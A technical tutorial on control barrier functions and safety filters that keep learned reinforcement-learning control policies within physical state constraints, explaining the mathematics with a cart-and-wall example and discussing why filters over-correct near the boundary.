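# Barrier functions for keeping learned control policies within state constraints, and why they over-correct near the boundary

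## State constraints and learned policies: the background

A control barrier function is a mathematical tool for keeping a moving system within a set of permitted states. It turns a limit on the state, such as staying off a wall or below a certain speed, into a limit on the action at each moment. Software called a safety filter then changes any action that would break that limit. Control engineers developed the tool for controllers they had designed by hand, but since the late 2010s researchers have also applied it to policies that computers learn by trial and error. The filter can prevent collisions, but it can also change actions more than necessary, especially when the system is close to the limit.

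### The system, the policy and the constraint

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as positions and speeds. The action u is what the controller chooses, such as a motor torque, a steering angle, or a commanded velocity. Most work on barrier functions assumes that the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f is how the system moves when the action is zero, and g is how strongly the action affects that motion.

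For example, a cart moves along a straight track with a wall at x = 1. Its state is its position x in metres, and its action is a commanded velocity u in metres per second, which it follows exactly, so ẋ = u. The reward increases as the cart gets closer to the wall, as it might if the cart had to unload at a dock, so the positions with the highest reward are also the most dangerous.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for each state. In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts its policy towards actions that led to more reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The goal of training is to maximise the expected return, the average over the runs the policy might produce.

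To find better actions, the learner has to try some that its current policy does not favour. With continuous actions, the policy typically outputs a mean and a spread, and training samples from that distribution, which adds randomness called exploration noise. A cart whose policy has settled on a mean of 0.1 m/s at some position may still receive 0.3 m/s on one step and −0.1 m/s on the next. Engineers often drop the noise at deployment and execute the mean, as *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does with a humanoid robot. The noise stays during training, and *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) names it as a basic reason why learners take unsafe actions.

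A state constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment of every run. For the cart it is x ≤ 1.

### Why a penalty or a cost budget is not enough

The simplest way to keep a cart with a learned policy from hitting a wall is to subtract a penalty from the reward when it crashes. But training maximises average reward, so a policy that sometimes crashes can still score higher than one that never does. Suppose a fast approach gains 10 more reward than a slow one that never crashes, but crashes in 5% of runs, with a penalty of 100 per crash. The fast approach still scores higher on average, by 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. With a penalty of 1,000 it would score lower, but an approach that gains the same 10 and crashes in 0.5% of runs would again score 5 higher. In general, for a gain g and a penalty P, the riskier approach scores higher whenever its crash probability is below g/P. Increasing the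 penalty lowers this threshold but never brings it to zero.

Using a penalty also creates practical problems. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) points out that the designer may scale the penalty wrongly and that the learner's estimates of future reward may extrapolate badly. Yang and colleagues note that when collisions are rare, the learner seldom experiences their consequences, which makes training slow and unstable.

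A second approach measures safety separately from reward. Each step carries a cost, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the designer requires the expected total cost of a run to stay below a budget d. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. It suits quantities that are averages, such as the typical delay in a network, but it does not limit the cost of any single run. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example with a budget of 25, in which a policy has zero cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is well within the budget, but one run in ten reaches four times the budget.

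They also trained policies with five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, ran each final policy 100 times without exploration noise, and averaged the cost of the worst ten runs. That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, even the mean cost was over budget, so the algorithm had failed to meet the limit on average cost. In the remaining combination, the mean cost of 19 was within budget, but the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. That policy had also nearly stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 where three other algorithms got about 25. Each figure comes from only one to four training runs, so the exact multiples deserve little weight, but they aren't needed to show that a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still far exceed it in its worst runs.

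One could set the cost budget to zero. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this formulation, arguing that a positive budget makes a tuning parameter part of the problem statement, since nobody has an acceptable number of catastrophic failures in mind. A zero budget suits a constraint that must never be violated, but it describes the policy wanted at the end of training, and *SB-TRPO* explicitly sets aside safety during training. Another option is to limit the cost at each step, so that a low cost at one step cannot offset a high cost at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does this, but the limit applies to the mean cost of a step, and the method tolerates violations during exploration while bounding their total.

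The cart's controller lacks a test that it can apply to a given command, at the current position, before the cart moves.

### Safe set, forward invariance and safety filter

The safe set is the set of states that satisfy the constraint. A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it. A safety filter between the policy and the system passes actions that meet the barrier condition and replaces any other action with the nearest one that does.

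In symbols, the designer picks a smooth function h that is positive inside the region, zero on its edge and negative outside. The safe set is C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0} and its boundary is h(x) = 0. For the cart, h(x) = 1 − x, which is just the distance to the wall: at x = 0.7 there are 0.3 metres left. Forward invariance means

x(0) ∈ C implies x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ 0.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a tutorial overview, uses this as the definition of safety. Safety is then a property of the set and the controller together, since a cart that always drives at 0.2 m/s eventually leaves C, while one that stops at x = 0.9 stays inside.

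Write u_prop for the proposed action, which comes from the policy, and u_exec for the executed action, which reaches the system. Write K(x) for the set of actions that meet the barrier condition at x, roughly those that do not let h fall too fast for the distance that remains. The filter computes

u_exec = the u in K(x) that minimises ‖u − u_prop‖².

The correction is u_exec − u_prop, and the intervention rate is the share of time steps on which it is not zero.

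The filter is attractive for reinforcement learning because its guarantee holds regardless of how good the policy is. An untrained network with a lot of exploration noise is as safe behind the filter as a fully trained one. The guarantee still requires a model of the system, on which it depends, and at least one action in K(x) at every safe state. If K(x) is empty, the problem has no solution, and *FAITH* (2026) notes that the filter then does not indicate which action would do the least harm.

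### From Nagumo to reinforcement learning

The mathematics goes back to 1942, when Mitio Nagumo, in Osaka, asked when the solutions of a differential equation stay inside a given set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated the German original into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Nagumo's condition is that from each point of the set there must be other points of the set, slightly later in time, lying almost exactly in the direction of motion. This ensures that at least one solution stays inside, and a further regularity condition extends the result to all solutions. In the modern version, h must not be decreasing anywhere on the boundary. For the cart, ḣ = −u, so at the wall the command must not point into the wall. Other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s it reappeared as the barrier certificate, which Stephen Prajna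 and Ali Jadbabaie used to verify systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. A certificate is a function that is at most zero on the starting states, is positive on the unsafe states, and never increases as the system runs. Finding one proves that the system cannot reach the unsafe states.

A certificate checks a system whose controller is already fixed. In 2007 Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer extended the idea to systems whose input is still to be chosen, and introduced the name control barrier function. Their condition effectively requires an input that keeps h from falling at every state, which Ames and colleagues describe as stronger than necessary. Under it, the cart could never move towards the wall, even from ten metres away. Aaron Ames and co-authors relaxed the condition in 2014 and refined it in 2017, so that h may fall inside the safe set at a rate that shrinks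 to zero at the boundary. They also showed how to enforce it by solving a small optimisation problem at every control step. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), Cheng, Orosz and colleagues put such a filter around reinforcement-learning algorithms that do not themselves use a model of the system. They claim the first algorithm of this kind, but the claim is fairly narrow, since they cite earlier work combining barriers with learning by Li Wang and colleagues in 2017 and Motoya Ohnishi and colleagues in 2018.

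### What over-correction means

The experiments of Cheng and colleagues show how well a filter can work. In one, a simulated pendulum had to balance upright without tilting more than one radian either way, and the filter started with a model that had 40% errors in mass and length. Two standard learning algorithms violated the limit severely during training, but with the filter they never exceeded it. The first filtered policy let the pendulum lean at the edge of the safe region, where the filter held it, but by the last policy the corrections had fallen to zero.

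This result is less general than it looks, for two reasons. The upright position is as far from the boundary of the safe set as the pendulum can get, so learning the task also taught the policy to avoid triggering the filter. The method also trains a second network to reproduce earlier corrections and adds its output to the proposed action, so some of the correction now happens before the filter. The cart is a harder case because it is rewarded for moving towards the wall, and a better policy may well need the filter more often.

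Over-correction means corrections that are larger or more frequent than the constraint requires and that reduce task performance. Corrections can be too large without being too frequent, and vice versa.

Suppose the cart is at x = 0.5 m, the controller updates ten times a second, and the policy proposes 0.4 m/s, which a cautious filter reduces to 0.1 m/s. This correction of −0.3 m/s is too large, because the proposed command would have moved the cart only to 0.54 m, leaving almost half a metre in which to stop. Now suppose the policy holds the cart at x = 0.98 m on average, but exploration noise keeps producing commands that are slightly too fast, and the filter reduces each by about 0.01 m/s. Each correction is small and may be necessary given the command, but the corrections are too frequent if the policy could have done the job just as well without triggering them. A log that records only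 the total correction can't be used to distinguish these two problems, since two corrections of 0.5 and a hundred of 0.01 have the same total.

A filter that always picks the permitted action nearest to the policy's proposal can still over-correct, because "nearest" applies only to one step and to the barrier condition the designer has chosen. If that condition is stricter than the state constraint requires, even the smallest change that satisfies it is too big. Making the smallest change at each step also need not minimize the total change over time. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes a filter that estimates future corrections and may adjust an already permitted command so as to avoid larger changes later. That filter could intervene more often and still interfere less overall. Neither the number of interventions nor their total size measures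 the policy's return. As *FAITH* points out, staying close to the proposed action is a different objective from doing the task well.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that adding a filter to a stable controller can also make the system cycle endlessly or settle at new resting points short of its goal. They study linear systems with linear controllers, so these effects can occur without a neural network or exploration noise.

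*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for a simulated walking robot trained for a million steps at two settings of the barrier. With the tighter setting, the filter intervened on 85% of steps and the mean return fell to about 26. With the looser setting, the return was 3,405, but the violation rate was 84.5%, because the filter was allowed to break its own condition and did so almost all the time. The difference in return does not measure the effect of needless corrections, because the second policy got its return largely by violating the constraint. Some of the corrections in the first run were therefore presumably necessary, and the high intervention rate alone does not show how many. To call a correction needless, one has to show that a policy or a filter could have satisfied the constraint without it.

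The practical problem in building such a filter is to avoid unnecessary corrections while still guaranteeing that every trajectory stays in the safe set.

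## Defining the barrier and computing the correction

To build the filter, the designer chooses h, works out how fast h changes under a given action, sets a lower bound on that rate, and computes the action nearest to the policy's that satisfies that bound. The designer's main choices are h and the barrier gain α, which together determine how early and how strongly the filter acts.

### Choosing h

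The function h must be continuously differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere and the slope changes without jumps. For the cart, h(x) = 1 − x satisfies this. For a robot moving in a plane near a round obstacle, Yang and colleagues use the distance between the two centres minus the two radii, h(q) = ‖q − p‖ − (r_robot + r_obstacle), where q is the robot's position and p is the obstacle's.

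Many functions describe the same safe set, but they are not interchangeable. The cube (1 − x)³ is also positive before the wall, zero at it and negative beyond it. But its slope at x = 1 is zero, so its rate of change there is zero whether the cart is driving into the wall or backing away, and a test based on that rate would allow both motions. The main theorem in the 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues therefore requires the gradient of h to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary.

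Older papers often use a function that grows to infinity at the boundary, such as 1/h, which is where the word "barrier" comes from. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) analyse both this form and one that falls to zero at the boundary, and point out that unbounded values may be undesirable in real-time software. A function that falls to zero also keeps a meaningful value outside the safe set, which helps if a disturbance pushes the system across the boundary.

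### The barrier condition

By the chain rule, the rate of change of h along the motion ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u is

ḣ = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u.

L_f h and L_g h are Lie derivatives, a standard shorthand for the two products. L_f h is a single number, the rate at which h would change if the action were zero. L_g h is a row of numbers, one for each component of the action, and each is how much one unit of that component adds to ḣ. For the cart, f = 0, g = 1 and the slope of h is −1, so L_f h = 0, L_g h = −1 and ḣ = −u.

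The barrier condition is

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + αh(x) ≥ 0,

or simply ḣ ≥ −αh. The gain α is a positive number with the unit "per second". The product αh is the fastest rate at which h may fall.

A function h is a control barrier function if some available action meets this condition at every state that matters. In the formal definition that Ames and colleagues give, αh becomes α(h), where α may be any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the requirement is

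sup over u in U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)) for all x in D.

Here U is the set of actions the system can execute, D is a region that contains the safe set, and "sup" is the best rate that any action in U can achieve. The set of permitted actions, K(x), contains every u in U that satisfies the condition at x. For the cart, u = 0 satisfies it everywhere in the safe set, whatever the gain.

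### Computing the nearest permitted action

When the filter runs, the state x is known, so L_f h, L_g h and αh are plain numbers and the condition is linear in u. Finding the nearest permitted action is then a quadratic program, the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints:

minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −αh.

With a single constraint and no bounds on the action, one can solve this by hand. Let s = L_f h + L_g h u_prop + αh, the amount by which the proposed action clears the condition. If s ≥ 0, the filter changes nothing. If s < 0, it has to add a correction d that raises the left-hand side by −s, so L_g h d = −s. Split d into a part parallel to the vector L_g hᵀ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on L_g h d and only makes d longer, so the shortest correction has none. That leaves d = λL_g hᵀ with λ‖L_g h‖² = −s,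 and therefore

u_exec = u_prop + max(0, −(L_f h + L_g h u_prop + αh)) · L_g hᵀ / ‖L_g h‖².

For the robot near the round obstacle, L_g h is a unit vector pointing directly away from the obstacle. Suppose the robot has 0.5 m of clearance, α is 1 per second, and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.3 m/s sideways. Then s = −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. The filter reduces the approach speed to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

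Yang and colleagues use the closed form because they train in 4,096 simulated environments at once, where solving an optimisation problem numerically at every step would take a lot of computation. Computation is less of an obstacle when controlling a single machine. Ames, Xu and colleagues cite similar quadratic programs that ran at 200 to 1,000 updates a second on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars.

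Which action is nearest also depends on the units of the action. If one component is a force in newtons and another a torque in newton-metres, the plain distance weights one newton and one newton-metre equally. The usual remedy is to minimise (u − u_prop)ᵀW(u − u_prop), where W is a positive definite weight matrix. The same derivation then gives a correction along W⁻¹L_g hᵀ, so a component with a large weight changes little and the others change more.

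### Why the condition gives forward invariance

At the boundary h = 0, so the condition reduces to ḣ ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition. With a constant gain there is also a direct argument that gives a number. Multiply h by e^{αt} and differentiate:

d/dt (e^{αt}h) = e^{αt}(ḣ + αh) ≥ 0.

The product e^{αt}h(t) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ e^{−αt}h(0). If h starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative. A cart that starts 0.2 m from the wall with α = 1 per second is still at least 0.074 m away after one second and 0.027 m after two.

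The inequality is also useful outside the safe set. If the limit were a painted line and the cart had slipped past it to x = 1.05, h would be −0.05 and the condition would be u ≤ −0.05α, so the cart would have to reverse. Controllers that meet the condition on all of D therefore bring the system back towards the safe set after a small disturbance, which Ames and colleagues consider a practical advantage.

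The theorem assumes that the executed action is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, so it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. This guarantees that the equation of motion has exactly one solution. Ames, Xu and colleagues prove that the action from their quadratic program is Lipschitz continuous when the functions in the program are Lipschitz continuous and the action always affects the barrier's rate of change. They say that this continuity is no longer guaranteed when the program also includes bounds on the action. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) also gives conditions for Lipschitz continuity.

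A policy that samples random actions is not a function of the state, so it cannot be a continuous one. The exponential bound still applies, because it requires only that the condition hold at almost every moment along the path the system takes. A filter on a computer cannot ensure even that, because it checks the action only at separate instants.

### What the gain does

For the cart, the barrier condition is −u + α(1 − x) ≥ 0, or u ≤ α(1 − x), which sets a speed limit proportional to the remaining distance. At x = 0.8, that distance is 0.2 m. If the policy requests 0.5 m/s and α is 1 per second, the limit is 0.2 m/s and the correction is −0.3 m/s. If α is 5 per second, the limit is 1.0 m/s and the filter leaves the request unchanged.

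A small gain makes the filter act early. If the policy always requests 0.5 m/s, the filter starts to act when the distance to the wall falls to 0.5/α. From there the cart follows the limit exactly, and the distance shrinks exponentially at rate α. The table gives the results for a cart that starts at x = 0 and has to reach x = 0.98.

| Gain α (per second) | Distance from the wall at which the filter starts to act | Time to reach x = 0.98 | Greatest deceleration |
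| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 m | 4.2 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 0.25 m | 2.8 s | 1.0 m/s² |
| 5 | 0.10 m | 2.1 s | 2.5 m/s² |

Without a filter the trip takes just under 2.0 s, so a gain of 1 more than doubles the time and a gain of 5 increases it by less than a tenth. All three gains keep the cart off the wall in continuous time with a perfect model, so the safety theorem gives no reason to prefer a small gain. A small gain has advantages that the theorem does not cover, because a higher gain requires harder braking, leaves less room for errors in the model, and needs faster sampling.

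Ames and colleagues describe the barrier condition as minimally restrictive, but it can still cause over-correction. They show that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded safe set whose boundary meets the gradient requirement, then h satisfies the definition for some function α. This establishes only that a suitable α exists, so the particular gain a designer picks can still be stricter than the constraint requires.

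### Filtering at discrete time steps

A digital controller picks an action, holds it for a time Δt, and picks again. In discrete time, the condition compares h at one step with h at the next:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Applying the condition k times guarantees that h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)^k h(0), the discrete counterpart of the exponential bound. *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions* (2025) credits the condition to Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*. Definitions differ slightly on whether γ can equal 1, the value at which the system may reach the boundary in one step. *Koopman-Based Linear MPC for Safe Control using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) excludes it.

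For the cart, h(next) = h − Δt·u. Substituting the speed limit u ≤ αh gives h(next) ≥ (1 − αΔt)h, so γ = αΔt. With ten updates a second, a gain of 5 gives γ = 0.5, and a gain of 10 gives γ = 1, the highest safe value. At a gain of 15, the continuous-time formula would allow 3 m/s at x = 0.8, and the cart would hit the wall 0.2 m away because it would travel 0.3 m before the next check. The highest safe gain is therefore 1/Δt.

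The discrete condition is generally harder to enforce because u appears inside h. Agrawal and Sreenath show that the quadratic program becomes a nonlinear program, although under certain conditions it reduces to a quadratic program with quadratic constraints. For the robot near the round obstacle, the permitted next positions lie outside a circle. That region is not convex, so the standard solvers for quadratic programs don't apply.

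Yang and colleagues avoid this by using the continuous-time formula in a discrete-time simulation and bounding the error. They consider a robot whose velocity equals its action v. Over one step,

h(q + Δt·v) = h(q) + Δt∇h(q)·v + R ≥ (1 − αΔt)h(q) − |R|,

where R is the error from treating h as a straight line over the step. If no single error exceeds μ(Δt), the accumulated errors are at most a geometric series, μ(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) with ρ = 1 − αΔt, which adds up to μ/(αΔt). Their theorem states that

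h(q_k) ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(q_0) − μ(Δt)/(αΔt) for every step k.

The theorem requires that h be a continuously differentiable barrier function, that 0 ≤ 1 − αΔt < 1, and that the discrete-time trajectories stay within some closed and bounded region. The filtered controller must also be locally Lipschitz and meet the continuous-time condition everywhere. Since μ(Δt) shrinks faster than Δt, the last term goes to zero as the steps get shorter.

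At any fixed step length, though, the last term is negative, so the theorem allows h to fall below zero by up to μ/(αΔt). Whether this happens depends on the curvature of h. For the cart, h is a straight line, so R is zero and the formula is exact. Distance from a round obstacle is a convex function, so R is never negative and the error makes the filter more cautious than necessary. When the robot has to stay inside a circle, the error can let it cross the boundary. For example, a robot in a circle of radius 1 m, with α = 1 per second, might always request 1 m/s along the edge. Each step carries it along a tangent and slightly outwards. With Δt = 0.1 s, it settles into an orbit 4.8 cm outside the circle, close to the theorem's limit of about 5 cm, even though it meets the continuous-time condition at every step. With Δt = 0.005 s, the orbit is 2.5 mm outside the circle.

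Yang and colleagues suggest steps of at most 0.01 s. The relevant step is the time each executed action stays in force, which can be longer than a step of the physics engine. Their humanoid simulation advances in 0.005 s steps, but the policy acts 50 times a second, so a filter that ran once per decision would have a Δt of 0.02 s. Exploration noise also makes the theorem's assumptions harder to satisfy. To cover random actions, μ has to be the largest error over every action the policy might issue, which is finite only if the range of actions is bounded.

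### When the action does not appear in the first derivative

Suppose the cart's action is now an acceleration, so that ẋ = v and v̇ = u, where v is the velocity. With h = 1 − x, the derivative ḣ = −v does not contain u, so L_g h is zero and the closed form would divide by zero. The barrier condition becomes −v + α(1 − x) ≥ 0, which depends only on the state. If it holds, every action is allowed, including full acceleration at the wall, and if it fails, no action is allowed.

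*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) defines the relative degree of h as the number of times h must be differentiated along the motion before the action appears. The relative degree is one for the cart with a velocity command and two for the cart with an acceleration command, since ḧ = −u. Limits on position usually have relative degree two when the action is a force or a torque.

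Their solution, the high-order control barrier function, applies the barrier condition repeatedly. For relative degree two, define

ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁h,

and then require ψ̇₁ + α₂ψ₁ ≥ 0, which does contain the action. For the cart ψ₁ = α₁(1 − x) − v, so ψ₁ ≥ 0 is exactly the speed limit from the velocity-controlled version. The condition on the acceleration works out as

u ≤ α₁α₂(1 − x) − (α₁ + α₂)v.

The gain α₁ sets the speed limit at each distance from the boundary, and α₂ sets how abruptly the filter enforces it. With both gains at 2 per second, a cart at x = 0.8 moving at 0.2 m/s may keep its speed but not increase it, and at 0.3 m/s it must brake at 0.4 m/s² or more.

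The condition on ψ̇₁ keeps ψ₁ nonnegative, and ψ₁ ≥ 0 in turn keeps h nonnegative. Each step assumes that the quantity starts nonnegative, so the guarantee covers only states where h and ψ₁ are both nonnegative. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise states that forward invariance holds on the intersection of the sets, not on the whole safe set.

This restriction matters for a cart at x = 0.8 moving at 1 m/s, where ψ₁ = −0.6. The filter initially requires braking at 3.2 m/s², which would stop the cart in 0.16 m if sustained. But the required braking decreases as the cart slows, and if the policy keeps commanding more speed, the cart hits the wall at 0.31 m/s after a third of a second, even though it has met the filter's condition throughout. Raising α₁ to 5 brings the starting state back under the guarantee, but the filter then requires braking at 5 m/s². Xiao and Belta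 note that one can usually choose the functions to include the starting state, except in extreme cases such as a cart already at the wall and still moving towards it.

They also replaced the constant gains with functions of other shapes and simulated a car closing on a slower one, starting 100 m behind it and required to stay at least 10 m away. With a square-root function in the second stage, the condition restricted the car from the very start, when it had 90 m to spare, and the car never reached its desired speed. Doubling the scale factor fixed this. A quadratic function restricted the car later but then required harder braking. After 20 s the car was still 13 m further back than necessary, compared with less than a millimetre under constant gains. Near the boundary a quadratic function is much smaller than a linear one (0.01 against 0.1 at h = 0.1), so it restricts the car less far away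 and more up close. The scale factors in that comparison also differed by a factor of up to 100, so the shape alone does not account for the 13 m.

Even with the right number of derivatives, the coefficient of the action can be zero at some states. Consider an acceleration-controlled cart that must stay between walls at −1 and 1, with h = 1 − x². Then ḧ = −2v² − 2xu, so the action has no effect on ḧ at x = 0. With α₁ = α₂ = 2, the condition at that point reduces to v² ≤ 2. If the cart passes the middle of the track at 1.5 m/s, no acceleration satisfies the condition, although both walls are a metre away. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a similar example and shows that no choice of the two functions solves the problem. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) uses a weaker requirement, the "least relative degree", which allows the coefficient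 to be zero at some states as long as the barrier condition can still be met there.

### Several constraints in one program

The cart between two walls is easier to handle with two barriers, h₁ = 1 − x and h₂ = 1 + x. In both, the coefficient of the action has constant size, and at x = 0 and 1.5 m/s they permit any acceleration between −10 and −2 m/s². Each barrier contributes one linear constraint to the same program:

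minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to L_f hᵢ + L_g hᵢ u ≥ −αᵢhᵢ for every i.

This form applies to barriers of relative degree one. For a high-order barrier, the constraint is its final condition, which is also linear in u. Bounds on the action add more linear constraints, and together the constraints may have no solution.

Applying the closed form to one constraint after another, instead of using a solver, can fail because satisfying the second constraint can break the first. Suppose a robot in the plane is at the tip of a wedge between two walls. One wall requires u_y ≥ 0 and the other requires 0.8u_x − 0.6u_y ≥ 0. The policy outputs (−1, 0), in metres per second. This action satisfies the first constraint but not the second, so the filter changes it to (−0.36, −0.48), which drives the robot into the first wall at 0.48 m/s. Solving the quadratic program enforces both constraints together and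 gives (0, 0).

Yang and colleagues keep the closed form in their navigation task by setting h to the smallest of the distances to all obstacles and walls and using only the gradient of the nearest one. This is fast, but the gradient jumps wherever two obstacles are equally near, so h is not continuously differentiable there, as their theorem requires. The filter also restricts motion only towards the nearest obstacle. A robot 0.20 m from one wall and 0.21 m from another has no limit on its speed towards the second wall, and at 3 m/s with ten updates a second it could hit that wall before the next update. Short steps and a cap on speed prevent most of these failures. Using one constraint per nearby obstacle prevents them more reliably but requires a solver.

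## Checking that the barrier is valid

The guarantee of forward invariance assumes that K(x) contains at least one action at every state in the safe set. Choosing h doesn't establish this, because it depends on how hard the actuators can push. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, therefore separates candidate functions from valid CBFs. A candidate is any smooth function whose safe set excludes the forbidden states. It becomes a valid CBF once someone has shown that some action within the real actuator limits meets the barrier condition at every state in that set.

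### Validity under actuator limits

Suppose the acceleration-controlled cart is 1 m from the wall, moving towards it at 2.5 m/s, and can brake at no more than a = 2 m/s². Stopping takes v²/(2a) = 1.56 m, so the cart will hit the wall whatever the filter does. Full braking only reduces the impact speed to 1.5 m/s. But a barrier on the gap alone has h = 1, comfortably inside the safe set. A better choice is

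h = gap − v²/(2a),

which is 1 − 1.56 = −0.56 here.

This second function is valid. Its rate of change is ḣ = −v − vu/a, which is zero under full braking (u = −a). The barrier condition asks for ḣ ≥ −αh, and −αh is never positive inside the safe set, so full braking satisfies it for every gain. (Since v² also counts speed away from the wall as a hazard, one should replace v with zero in h when the cart reverses.)

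A high-order barrier can be valid too, but only up to a certain speed. Its first stage requires v ≤ α₁·gap, and a cart that follows this limit exactly has to brake at α₁v. The brakes can do that only up to a speed of a/α₁, which is 1 m/s for α₁ = 2 per second. The braking barrier allows 2 m/s at a gap of 1 m. Raising α₁ allows a faster approach close to the wall but lowers the top speed at which the barrier is valid.

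Kim simulated a similar trade-off with a point mass that could accelerate at up to 5 m/s² among ten round obstacles, running 100 trials per setting. With both gains at 1 or 2, no trials ended in a collision at any speed cap from 1 to 5 m/s. With both at 5, between 50% and 82% did. The quadratic program had no solution in at most 8% of trials at any setting, so checking only for solver failures would have missed most of the collisions. Kim warns that zero collisions in a simulation do not prove that a barrier is valid.

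### The charge of circular reasoning

Kim's broader complaint is that some published safety guarantees are circular. The theorem on forward invariance applies only if h is a CBF, and assuming that it is one means assuming that a safe controller exists, which is most of what needs to be proved. Kim gives the example of a point mass that starts at a wall and moves into it at the speed of light. The same assumption lets someone "prove" that even this system is safe.

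In the pattern Kim describes, a paper presents theory for general systems, picks an h based on distance, and then tests the filter on a robot whose velocity it can command directly. Such a robot can always avoid fixed obstacles by stopping instantly. In Kim's simulations, even a crude rule that only kept the next position clear of obstacles produced no collisions with velocity-controlled robots. The same kind of rule, looking two steps ahead, failed in 87–93% of trials with the point mass. The velocity-controlled cart is also an easy case because a zero command is always safe, so success with it is weak evidence that a filter will work on a machine with momentum.

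Kim calls the problem recurring but doesn't count the papers that have it, so the tutorial supports the reasoning behind the complaint better than the claim that the problem is common. A velocity model can also be reasonable if a fast low-level controller tracks the commands, but the designer has to justify that assumption for the particular machine. Moving obstacles need a separate argument because stopping may not prevent a collision.

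### Braking and backup policies

The cart's stopping distance has a simple formula. Most machines have no such formula, but a computer can simulate the stop. The simulation needs a backup policy, such as full braking, and a backup set, such as all states where the cart is standing still clear of the wall, in which that policy can keep the system indefinitely. At each control step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state for T seconds. The backup barrier is nonnegative if the simulated path stays within the constraint and ends in the backup set. The set of such states is forward invariant under the backup policy, so a safe action always exists.

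For the cart with full braking, the smallest gap along the simulated path is gap − v²/(2a). If the backup policy brakes at only 1 m/s², the highest permitted speed at a gap of 1 m drops from 2 to 1.41 m/s. The barrier is still valid, but the filter now over-corrects because the cart can brake harder than the backup policy does. A short horizon has a similar effect. Stopping from 2 m/s at full braking takes 1 s, so with T = 0.5 s the filter would reject a state from which the cart could stop in time.

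In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2025) start with hand-designed backup policies and train a neural network as an additional one, using the value of the backup barrier as its reward. They call the algorithm the reinforcement learning backup shield (RLBUS). A badly trained network doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the filter counts a state as safe under the network only if the simulated path from that state stays within the constraints and reaches one of the original backup sets, where a hand-designed policy takes over. If the quadratic program is close to having no solution, the controller switches to a backup policy.

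Rabiee and Safari tested this on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and limited torque. The reward was highest at 0.8 radians from upright, outside the region that the two original backup policies could certify. After 100 episodes the certified region had grown to include that angle, so the return was higher than with the original backup policies alone. Neither filtered version violated the constraint during training. Enlarging the region in this way is also a remedy for over-correction. The theorem requires an exact model, backup sets that really are invariant, and an allowance for what happens between sampled points on the simulated path. The simulated pendulum has an exact model by construction, but a physical robot does not.

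### Reachability values and learned barriers

The cart can't stop faster than under full braking, so the braking barrier gives the largest possible safe set. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes that largest set for general systems. It assigns each state the lowest h that the system will reach from there under the best possible control, and the states with nonnegative values form the set. This gives the strongest guarantee, up to numerical error, but *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) notes that grid-based solvers are limited to fewer than five state variables.

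Their method evaluates one chosen policy instead of searching for the best one. With an exact model, the lowest h that the policy will ever reach is a valid barrier, although a poor policy gives a small safe set. They simulate the policy for a fixed time and don't require it to end in a backup set. The result is valid if the lowest point always comes before the simulation ends. On a simulated Segway, a 5 s horizon accepted states from which the filter later failed, while 10 s gave nearly the same set as 30 s. Too short a horizon therefore makes this method unsafe, whereas it only makes a filter with a backup set more cautious.

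The filter also needs the barrier's gradient, but taking the minimum of h over sampled times makes that gradient jump as the speed changes. Knoedler and colleagues reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve through the samples.

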